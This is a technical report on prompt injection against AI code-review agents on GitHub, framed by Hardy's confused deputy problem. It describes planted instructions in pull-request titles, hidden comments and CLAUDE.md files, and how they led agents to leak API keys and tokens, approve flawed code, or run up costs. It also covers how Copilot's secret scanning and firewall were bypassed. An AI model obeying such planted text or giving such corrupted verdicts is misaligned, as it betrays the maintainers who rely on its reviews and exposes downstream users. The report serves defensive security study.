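# Code-reviewing AI agents as confused deputies: injected instructions, and whether capability designs stop them

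## Code review agents and the confused deputy problem

A code review agent, or reviewer agent, is a language model with software tools that reads a proposed change to a program and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. Its operator, usually the team that maintains the program, gives it authority to read the project's files, run other programs and post public comments. Much of the text the agent reads comes from strangers. A stranger who plants instructions in that text may get the agent to use the operator's authority for their own ends.

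This kind of failure has been known as a confused deputy problem since Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that destroyed its owner's billing records after a user gave it the name of the billing file. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority because a less privileged party led it to. Hardy proposed changing how programs receive authority, and engineers are now trying versions of this remedy on language-model agents. The agent's problem differs somewhat from the compiler's, which limits how much the remedy can help.

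### What a reviewer agent reads, holds and can do

GitHub hosts repositories for many software projects. A repository contains a project's files and the history of every change to them. Someone who wants to change a project they do not control copies its repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, or line of development, into another. It has a title, a description, a discussion, automated test results and a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Reviewers comment on the diff line by line, and a project can require approving reviews before anyone merges the change.

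Much of this runs without a person present. Maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists what should happen when an event occurs, such as someone opening a pull request. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the event starts one or more jobs, each a series of steps that either execute commands or call a ready-made component. A reviewer agent can be one of these steps. The jobs run on a runner, which in GitHub's own service is normally a fresh virtual machine. GitHub also passes details of the event into the run, including the title and description written by the pull request's author.

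The agent receives a task from the maintainers along with text from whoever opened the pull request. It can usually read more than the diff. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, explores the rest of the repository and reads linked issues and other pull requests when it reviews a change, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Many agents also load an instruction file from the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent software treats as guidance from the operator.

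The agent's access matters as much. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran reviewer agents on live repositories, describes what such an agent typically has. It holds an access token, a string that GitHub accepts as proof of permission, which in the set-ups considered allows writing to the repository. It also has a shell, a command line from which it can run programs on the runner. It can post comments that every contributor sees, and in some configurations it can trigger further workflows or approve the change. An agent misled by an attacker could therefore publish its own token in a comment, approve a malicious change or add a back door to the files that control how the project is built. With open-source software, the damage would extend to everyone who installs the result.

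Isbarov and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. They study only fully automated review, where an outsider's pull request starts the agent without a maintainer's approval. A maintainer who withholds approval stops every attack of this kind, but the outsider's contribution then doesn't get the automated review the project wanted.

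### How many projects use them

By GitHub's own count, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site by March 2026, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Demand for these reviews comes partly from pull requests started by agents, which now make up about 40% of the site's total, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* in October.

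Independent counts are lower but show the same trend. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signatures left by AI products. They found 4.1 million review events from twelve products, including CodeRabbit, Copilot, Gemini Code Assist and OpenAI Codex. Agents had reviewed 248,641 of the 2.8 million pull requests written by agents. The number of these agent-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. The median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same one, so the reviewing agent will often read a stranger's text before any maintainer does.

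*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,938 active repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) each and found that 6,345, about 3%, had at some point included a coding agent in a workflow. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old. In early October 2026 the sample contained 9,265 current workflows with a coding agent, 38.4% of them apparently for review. The 3% doesn't count projects that turn on a hosted reviewer in their settings without writing a workflow file, and the sample excludes small repositories. In a plain search of GitHub in September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude component, compared with 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini.

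The newest products have several models review the same change. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 1 December 2026) reports that Copilot now uses between three and eight reviewers, depending on the price tier, and merges their findings into one review. In GitHub's tests, the cheapest tier had a median cost of 19 cents per review and caught an estimated 57% of issues, while the most expensive cost $7.90 and caught 67%. The reviewers in the cheapest tier vote, so a reviewer misled by an injected instruction may be outvoted. But GitHub measured how many bugs the reviewers found, not whether they resisted planted instructions, and they are all exposed to the same instructions because they read the same pull request.

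### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text. It answers by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything that came before, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in the material so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In a pull request, such a line could be in the description, a comment or the code. SQL injection, an older attack, smuggles commands into a database through something like a web form, but programmers can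 prevent it completely by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, a separation that language models lack.

### Hardy's compiler

The events behind Hardy's paper took place around 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file for it to write debugging information to. To learn which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare's engineers had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. This required a permission called the "home files license", which let the compiler write to files in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.

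A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the home files license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several ways to make the compiler check the file name before it writes, and none of them works. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse everything in SYSX either, because the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave STAT and other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler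 whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody granted the compiler its license. To foresee this, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, while each new restriction broke programs that had been working.

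Hardy attributes the problem to a compiler that "serves two masters". It ran with the authority of the customer who invoked it and, through its license, with Tymshare's. It should have used the license only to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority a given request to the operating system relied on.

Tymshare's first fix was a new system call, a request a program can make of the operating system, that let the compiler "switch hats" and act under one authority at a time. If the compiler tried to open BILL under the customer's authority, the operating system would refuse. This solved the immediate problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The changes also spread through the system when they should have stayed in one place.

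Hardy came to prefer granting authority through capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file, a reference that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to the output's destination. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to it to pass. Typing BILL would have no effect because the compiler would no longer open files by name.

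Ordinary computers have something close to this in the file descriptor, a handle to one open file that fixes whether its holder may read, write or both. A program cannot obtain one by guessing; another program has to hand it over. Teaching slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, use file descriptors in their version of the story, in which a small launcher with few rights of its own opens the debugging file and gives the compiler the handle.

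Hardy had a stake in this conclusion, since by 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, which record who may use each resource. He gives no figures, but his diagnosis does not depend on this claim. His warning about half measures matters more here, because agents run on platforms not designed around capabilities. He writes that some systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms got more of the combined disadvantages than of the advantages.

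The vocabulary that later work uses fits the story well. Authority is the ability to cause an effect on a resource, such as writing to a file. The compiler had authority over a whole directory when its statistics needed one file. This authority was ambient, meaning that the compiler could use it merely by running, without selecting which grant it was relying on. Designation is picking out the resource, which the customer did by typing a name, and anyone can type a name whether or not they have a right to the thing it refers to. A capability joins the two: it is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. (Writers on AI more often use "capability" for what a model is able to do, which is a separate matter.)

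Ambient authority is common in the workflows that run agents today. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that, among workflows that an issue or comment can trigger, 85% restrict who may trigger them, but only 19% explicitly state what the access token may do. The rest rely on default permissions set for the whole repository or organisation, not for a particular task.

### The compiler and the reviewer agent

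Like the compiler, the reviewer agent serves two parties. Its operator supplies the token, the shell and the task, while the pull request's author supplies the text and wants a favourable result. If planted text leads the agent to misuse its token, GitHub carries out the request because the token is valid, much as Tymshare's operating system accepted a valid license. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in a chain of agents. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, one message contains a request for payment, and the agent forwards that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot determine that a stranger's email prompted the call.

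An agent can be wrong about what job it was given, whereas Tymshare's compiler was not. The compiler's job was to write debugging output to the place the customer indicated, and only the place was a problem, so a capability that determines the place is a complete fix. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that leak data while summarising web pages, describes the difference in terms of principals, the parties for whom a program acts. In the traditional cases the ambiguity is over which principal the deputy serves, while with a language model it is over what the principal intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of everything in front of it, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules.

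Suppose a reviewer agent holds a single capability, which lets it post one review on one pull request. Planted text cannot make the agent overwrite the project's files or publish a release, because the agent has no capability to do either. The text may still lead it to call a dangerous change harmless. This is a corrupted verdict, in which an attacker influences the review's conclusion without making the agent misuse any tool or credential. Hardy's compiler did not have this problem, because nobody relied on it for judgments.

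David C draws a stronger conclusion from the same contrast. He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit what a successful attack can achieve and abandon the application if they cannot accept the remaining risk. He reasons from how models work and gives no success rate for attacks, and some operators might accept a low enough rate. He also repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. This rule would severely restrict code review agents. A stranger on GitHub can read and comment on a public project but cannot approve changes to it, so an agent reading the stranger's pull request would have the same limits.

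Most operators want more from the agent than that, and they have three sorts of protection available. Prompt-level defences try to make the model ignore planted text, through wording, marking, training or filtering. Allowlists fix which tools, commands, destinations or people the system permits, regardless of whether the model has been misled about its task. Designs from capability research give the agent only the authority a task needs, so that a misled agent has little to misuse. The question is which part of the risk each removes, and whether any protects the verdict, which the agent has to reach by reading what the stranger wrote.

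## How text under review turns into an action by the reviewer

An instruction planted in a pull request causes harm only if a model reads it and a program with authority then acts on the model's output. Different people control the several steps between the pull request and that action, and a check could be added at each one.

### From a stranger's text to the runner

The process starts when an outsider submits text. Isbarov and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot push changes to the project's main branch or access its secrets, the passwords and keys that maintainers store for their workflows. The attacker can do only what GitHub lets any stranger do, such as post a comment or open a pull request from a copy of the repository, but controls every character of what they submit. Maintainers can restrict who posts, but a project that wants outside contributions has to let strangers write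 something.

A new pull request or comment starts a job only if the maintainers' workflow file lists that type of event, so maintainers decide who can set the agent running. They can require that whoever triggered the event has write access to the repository, or they can approve each run by hand. The ready-made components they use to build workflows give them little help with this. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 components that looked AI-assisted, of which 301 turned out not to use a language model. They found an input for a prompt in 453 and a setting for who may call the component in only 21. They relied mainly on each component's declared settings, so they may have missed some components that check the caller internally.

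By default, GitHub also withholds a repository's secrets from jobs that start from a stranger's copy of the project. But an agent usually needs one of those secrets, the API key for its model, to run. A project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' work can switch to a trigger called pull_request_target, which runs the job with the project's own permissions and secrets. Isbarov and colleagues switched to this trigger in the Gemini workflow they tested, so their Gemini results apply to projects that have given up the default protection.

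Next, the agent's software assembles the prompt. It combines text written by the component's developer with the task set by the maintainers, then copies in text from the event, such as the title and description. It usually also puts the proposed version of the project's files on the runner for the agent to read. A check at this step would control which text goes into the prompt and how the software marks it. A developer could leave out the title, for example, but not the diff, because every reviewer needs it.

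The model reads all this and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a file or post a comment. The outsider can influence what the model produces, but no one fully controls it. Training can make the model less likely to obey planted text, and the agent's software can refuse calls to tools that the maintainers have not permitted.

If the software accepts the call, the runner carries it out with the operator's credentials, so it matters what those credentials permit and where they are stored. Isbarov and colleagues found that the standard component for copying a repository onto the runner also leaves the access token in a settings file alongside the project's files. Microsoft (2026) found a different gap in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running Claude on GitHub. The software could remove secrets from the environment of programs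 that the agent ran through the shell, but it did not protect the agent's file-reading tool in the same way. The researchers used that tool to reach the project's Anthropic API key. Anthropic has since blocked the tool from accessing the relevant system files.

The outsider can't use a stolen token until it leaves the runner. An operator can block connections to unknown servers, but a reviewer agent has to post on GitHub, where the outsider can read its posts. The token can also leak through the run's public log or a commit. A check at this last step could scan the output for secrets, or hold it until a separate program approves it.

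Planted text can take effect even if the agent never calls a tool. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks that steer the agent's own tools from attacks that pass through the agent's answer into an ordinary program. Their example is a workflow in the repository for OpenAI's Codex, which gave an agent the text of each new issue (a bug report or request, which any user can post) and asked it to choose labels. A second job, which used no model, read the answer and applied the labels. The worst result there is a wrongly labelled issue, but a project could connect a reviewer in the same way, with a later job that merges whatever the agent approves. Removing the agent's tools would not protect that project, because the later job has the authority to merge.

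### Where the planted text enters

Titles and descriptions are the simplest entry point. The software passes them to the model as part of an ordinary user message. Isbarov and colleagues report that the leading models increasingly resist instructions placed in user messages. GitHub delivers titles and descriptions as separate fields, so they are relatively easy to mark or drop.

The code and its comments are harder to deal with, since reading them is the reviewer's job. Some of this text comes from outside the pull request. Isbarov and colleagues mention comments inside third-party packages and web pages that an agent fetches while it works, whose authors may have no connection with the project. Running the proposed code as part of the job, for example to test it, is a separate danger. The outsider's commands then run on the runner even if the model follows no injected instructions, so defences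 against prompt injection don't prevent this.

Some text is visible to the model but hidden from people. GitHub's pages do not display an HTML comment, which is a note written into a description's source text, but an agent that receives the source will read it. Invisible characters can also hide text inside a file. Isbarov and colleagues cite the Rules File Backdoor, which Karliner described in 2025, where such characters hid instructions in the files that guide coding assistants, so that the instructions survived human review. Hidden text particularly weakens the safeguard of having a maintainer approve each run, because the maintainer does not see all the text the model will read.

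Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md carry more authority than any of these, because the model receives them as the operator's guidance. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request or edit the existing one. If the runner uses the proposed version of the project, the model gets its review instructions from the unmerged pull request it is reviewing. Training a model to distrust strangers' text doesn't help much here, because the file appears to come from the operator. Isbarov and colleagues consider this the more dangerous route, and two of their instruction-file attacks also worked on two other repository hosts, GitLab and Hugging Face.

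Earlier tests on coding assistants suggested that models readily follow such files. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a test framework whose 314 attacks got assistants to execute malicious commands up to 84% of the time. In those tests, a developer was at the keyboard and the project had already adopted the poisoned file, whereas a reviewer agent runs unattended and the file arrives with the change under review.

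### What an attack can achieve

The most serious harm is usually credential theft, because the thief can keep using the credentials elsewhere. Microsoft points out that a runner may hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services, as well as GitHub's own token. GitHub's token expires when the job ends, but many of the others work until somebody revokes them.

An attacker may also get the agent to make an unauthorised change itself, such as editing a file or approving a pull request. Scanning the output for tokens would not catch this, because no secret leaves the runner. A defence has to limit what the agent's credentials permit or check the change before it takes effect.

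Corrupted verdicts leave even less trace. When Isbarov and colleagues tested for stolen tokens or altered files, a program could check whether the attack had worked by inspecting the repository afterwards. They needed a second model to judge whether planted text had made a review miss a malicious change, and then had to read every reported verdict themselves. A maintainer sees only a favourable review, which looks the same whether the agent was misled or overlooked the problem.

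Outsiders can also waste the operator's money and keep the reviewer from doing useful work. Every automatic review uses paid model calls and runner time. In Copilot's most expensive tier, a hundred junk pull requests would cost about $790. An outsider can do this without injected instructions if anyone can trigger the workflow, but planted text that gives the agent extra work could raise the bill. Someone who steals an API key can also run up the bill, because their model use is charged to the operator's account.

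### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, demonstrated the whole path from injected instructions to stolen credentials in products from three vendors. They called the attack Comment and Control because the attacker used text on GitHub both to send the instructions and to receive the credentials, and so needed no server of their own.

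One of the three products was a reviewer agent, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which examines pull requests for security flaws. According to Guan's account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the software copied the pull request's title into the prompt unaltered, set no limit on which tools the agent could use, and passed all its own secrets to the agent's process. A planted title led the agent to collect those secrets and include them in its findings, which the software then posted as a comment on the pull request. The outsider supplied only the title and did not first break into GitHub or steal a password.

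Google's Gemini CLI Action handles routine coding tasks and responds to issues. In one case, text planted in an issue's title and comments led the agent to publish the project's Gemini API key in a comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code when a maintainer assigns it an issue, had the strongest protection. The researchers hid their instructions in an HTML comment, so a maintainer would see a harmless request and assign it. GitHub had put three safeguards on the runner, but the attack got past all of them. The first removed secrets from the agent's shell, but the agent could still read them from other programs on the same machine. The second scanned outgoing changes for tokens in their usual form, but the agent had written them in a different form. The third was a firewall that allowed connections only to listed sites. GitHub was on the list because the agent has to deliver its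 work there, and the agent sent the credentials out in its own pull request.

All three vendors confirmed the findings. The table combines Guan's account with the vendors' responses as reported in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | Credentials exposed | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | $100 | Blocked one system tool and added security advice to the documentation |
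| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 | Called it a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but told Guan that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That leaves operators to keep untrusted pull requests away from it, which they may not have known to do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the vendors issued a public advisory or a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw, so users of older versions had no notice of the risk.

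Guan objects that the fixes did too little to restrict the agents' tools. Google changed the wording that the model reads, but the Gemini agent could still do everything it could do before. Anthropic removed one tool instead of granting only those a security review needs, and Guan points out that other tools can reach the same information. Guan had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so at that stage the objection to it rested on its design.

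Later findings gave it some support. Microsoft's work on the file-reading tool, published in June, concerned a different Anthropic component but also found one route to the secrets closed and another open. In August the security firm Novee reported a flaw in Gemini CLI that again exposed credentials held by another program on the runner. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* gives its severity as 10 out of 10. Novee also found that in a Codex workflow for spotting duplicate issues, a planted instruction could outlast a single run because one agent could leave a file that misled the next. The vendors fixed these flaws too, but Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar set-ups.

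Guan concludes that only allowlists are defensible for tools, secrets and network access. But in the Copilot case, the firewall was an allowlist that worked as intended, and the credentials still got out through a permitted destination. To prevent this, GitHub would have needed to control what the agent could send as well as where, or to keep the credentials off that machine.

### The Cline package compromise

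The clearest case with real damage began with an agent that sorted GitHub issues rather than reviewing code. Cline makes a coding assistant, and developers install one version of it from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025 the company added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

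The agent's token let it read the repository and edit issues, but not change code. But the sorting job shared a cache, where jobs keep files to avoid rebuilding them each time, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An outsider who misled the agent could run code in the sorting job and use it to replace files in the cache. The release job would later load those files and run the outsider's code with its own credentials, which included the tokens for publishing Cline's software.

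The mistake resembles the one Hardy described. Nobody at Cline had decided that an issue-sorting agent should be able to affect releases. It could do so because GitHub lets every job in a repository reach the cache, even a job that doesn't use it. An engineer who checked the token's permissions would have seen nothing wrong. An agent can therefore have much more authority than its token's listed permissions suggest.

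The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. The company did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February, then removed the workflow within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, on the user's machine. Within about eight hours, Cline had released a corrected version and revoked the token. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but someone could have used the same token to distribute something much more harmful. Cline checked its other releases from the period and found no further tampering.

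Cline has not identified who took the token, or shown that they got it through the agent. Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository and denied testing it on the original, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. But Cline credits Khan with spotting signs of compromise in the nightly release jobs, which suggests that somebody else had used the attack. Wang and colleagues, citing the security firm Snyk, say that the full chain happened, from planted issue to published package. That is probably right, though Cline's own account does not confirm it.

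In its post-mortem, Cline calls its setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed the agent and said any future automation would have read-only access and no shell. It also stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials and gave up long-lived npm tokens. These changes all take authority away rather than relying on a model to recognise a planted instruction.

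### Attacks on real projects

Many projects let outsiders' text trigger actions this way. Wang and colleagues built a tool that traces such text through workflow files, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI components. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed that an outsider could exploit 496 of them. If each was in a different workflow, that is a little under 4% of the workflows. The researchers reported 187 previously unknown cases to the maintainers. Only 26 maintainers replied, and 24 of the cases were acknowledged or fixed.

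In 2025, the security firm Aikido found that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same problem, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*. CyberScoop reports that some of the projects Aikido examined reserved major tasks for trusted maintainers, while others let outsiders trigger the agent. These findings do not show how often anyone has exploited the problem.

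There is less evidence of actual attacks. Microsoft began its research because it had seen attempts at prompt injection in public repositories. The best-documented campaign ran from 21 to 28 February 2026, when the account hackerbot-claw attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and others. The account described itself as an autonomous AI agent for security research, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog found its malicious issues and pull requests in two of the company's public repositories. Datadog uses language models to look for malicious pull requests among the nearly 10,000 it receives each week, so attackers' text reaches those models too.

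The campaign's attacker ran code in more than half of the targeted repositories, according to Datadog Security Labs (2026), but mostly without deceiving a model. In one case StepSecurity analysed, a workflow triggered by pull_request_target ran the attacker's code with the project's permissions. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* lists five targets. The attacker ran code in four of them by exploiting ordinary weaknesses, such as a workflow that treated part of a file name as a command. The fifth attack used prompt injection, and Upwind lists code execution there only as possible and reports no stolen token.

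One attempt is too few to show that prompt injection works less well than the older methods, but attackers often don't need it. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow with a dangerous trigger or a flaw that lets outsiders insert commands, and removing a reviewer agent would fix neither problem.

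## What live tests on real repositories measured

Incidents and bug reports show that planted text can get past a reviewer agent's defences, but they don't show how reliably it does so or which models and settings stop it. To measure this, Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source framework that attacks agents in working GitHub repositories. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the revised version of their results, which were first published in June 2026.

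### How the tests worked

For each run, GitInject creates a temporary public repository and adds a workflow, some source code and the secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a pull request or an issue containing the planted text. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project. When the job ends, GitInject checks what happened and deletes the repository.

The researchers tested eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They used the providers' published examples unchanged, except for the trigger in the Gemini workflow. Six attacks use an instruction file added by the pull request. For each of Claude, Codex and Gemini, one file is meant to steal credentials and another to corrupt the verdict. Two more attacks have the same aims but use the pull request's description. Another two use an issue, one to steal a token and the other to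 make the agent list the owner's private repositories. The last attack wastes the operator's money.

Not every attack suits every workflow, so the researchers tested 23 combinations of the two. They ran each combination five times with each model they tried on it. To detect thefts, a program searched the repository for evidence, such as a token in a comment. This check uses no model, so planted text cannot mislead it.

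A separate test measured whether planted text could corrupt the reviewer's verdict. The pull request added code that compares a secret token with one submitted by a visitor. The comparison stops at the first wrong byte, so an attacker who times the responses can work out the token one byte at a time, in about 8,192 guesses instead of 2^256. A comment in the code wrongly described the comparison as safe, and the planted text told the reviewer not to report problems of this type. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each review against a rubric. The researchers also ran the reviewer without the planted text to check that it would normally find the flaw, and Claude did. With the planted instruction file in place, Claude wrote that the code handled token comparison appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security.

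### Results by entry point and model

Of the 23 combinations, 15 worked against at least one model. The table counts the attacks that succeeded against each of the nine main models. It leaves out the tests on Cline's workflow and the attack on the operator's budget.

| Model | Description or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
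| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models ignored every instruction planted in a description or an issue. GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the OpenAI models, obeyed the instructions in both descriptions it received. The two Gemini Flash models gave a corrupted verdict but did not leak credentials.

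Instruction files were far more effective. Seven models followed them, and each leaked a credential and overlooked the flaw. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini in the study, complied with every instruction file. These results do not cover models released since, including Claude Sonnet 5.

In Cline's workflow, anyone could start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. When running on GPT-4o mini, the agent read a planted issue and posted a list of the owner's private repositories, making the list visible to anyone who could read the issue. The Claude and Gemini models resisted the same request.

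The attack on the operator's budget worked in all four workflows where the researchers tried it, even with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had refused every other request planted in a description. The attack only makes the agent do more of its usual work, none of which is forbidden. A very long description that drew a very long answer from Opus 4.7 cost the operator $1.11. A refusal still cost $0.32, because the agent's software resends the whole conversation to the model at every step and the operator pays each time. The researchers project that a hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time, if neither GitHub nor a spending limit stopped them first. For most organisations this would be a nuisance, but a volunteer project might have to turn its reviewer off.

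### Why the same words work in one place and fail in another

The researchers put essentially the same instructions in descriptions and in instruction files, but the agent's software presented the descriptions as material for the task and the instruction files as the operator's guidance. Anthropic's component includes an instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and Google's software loads the equivalent file, GEMINI.md, as trusted memory about the project. A model trained to follow its operator and distrust other sources will therefore follow instructions from any outsider who can write to that file.

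The results allow 18 comparisons between the instruction file and the description as entry points, with the model and attack held constant. The attack worked only through the instruction file in 10 comparisons, through both in four, and through neither in four. It never worked through the description alone. The four comparisons in which both worked all involved GPT-4o mini or a Gemini Flash model.

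To check whether these results depended on the exact wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of a theft attack and ten of a verdict attack. They tried each paraphrase once through each entry point on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty worked as instruction files and failed as descriptions. For that model and workflow, at least, the entry point mattered much more than the phrasing.

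In the June version, Isbarov and colleagues argued that no amount of training could make a model reliably distinguish a project's real preferences from a malicious override in such a file. The two models that resisted are evidence against the strongest reading of this claim. The study does not show whether they resisted because of greater ability, different training or a different system prompt, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. The argument is more convincing for attacks that change the reviewer's verdict than for attacks that steal secrets. A request to publish a token looks suspicious in any file, but a project may have good reasons to tell its reviewer to skip certain checks, and a model has no obvious way to distinguish a real exemption from a planted one.

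### GitLab and Hugging Face

To see whether the problem was specific to GitHub, the researchers wrote similar review workflows for GitLab and Hugging Face, both using Claude Code. They tried one theft attack and one attack to corrupt the verdict, and both worked on both hosts when the instructions came in a CLAUDE.md file. At one entry point, however, GitHub and GitLab gave the same result while Hugging Face gave a different one, so the researchers warn against assuming that results carry over between platforms. They did not test GitLab's own agent, GitLab Duo, or other systems such as Jenkins and Bitbucket Pipelines.

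### Which settings helped, and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues also tested changes to the workflows' settings. They ran each change against nine of the attacks, leaving out the two that use issues. Four of the nine steal credentials, four corrupt the verdict and one wastes money. They also tested each change on five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or noticing missing tests. Each attack and task ran five times per setting.

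Removing the agent's access to shell commands was the broadest single defence. It stopped the credential thefts, which relied on commands to find the credentials. Attacks that corrupted verdicts or wasted money still worked, because an agent can write a misleading or very long review without running any commands.

The table gives the researchers' wider analysis of the available settings, part of which goes beyond what they measured in those runs.

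| Setting | What it stops | What survives | Cost to useful reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not leave GitHub's token among the project's files | Theft of the token from that place | Theft of the model's API key, corrupted verdicts, wasted spending | None |
| Remove shell commands from the agent's tools | The tested thefts | Corrupted verdicts, wasted spending | High if reviews need a shell |
| Remove instruction files from the proposed version | Attacks through those files | Attacks through descriptions, wasted spending | Genuine changes to instructions or documentation go unreviewed |
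| Run the agent only for the project's own members | All nine attacks, if they come from outsiders | Attacks by members | Outsiders get no automatic review |
| Limit the length of the input | Very large bills from one pull request | Theft, corrupted verdicts | Large genuine changes are refused |

The first setting takes one line in the workflow file, and any project can use it, with or without an agent. Google's example workflow already used it, so the attack that reads the stored token could not work there. The setting does not protect the Gemini API key, which another program on the runner holds in memory. The researchers recommend combining the setting with a restricted set of tools as a minimum for any reviewer that accepts strangers' work.

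Instruction files are hard to remove completely, though removing them seems a direct defense against the most successful attacks. The vendor decides which files the agent trusts, and the list keeps growing: during the study it expanded from text files such as CLAUDE.md to files that define custom commands and tools. The researchers did not test attacks through these newer file types, but a filter that removes only text files would leave them in place. A project would have to update its filter whenever a vendor added a new type.

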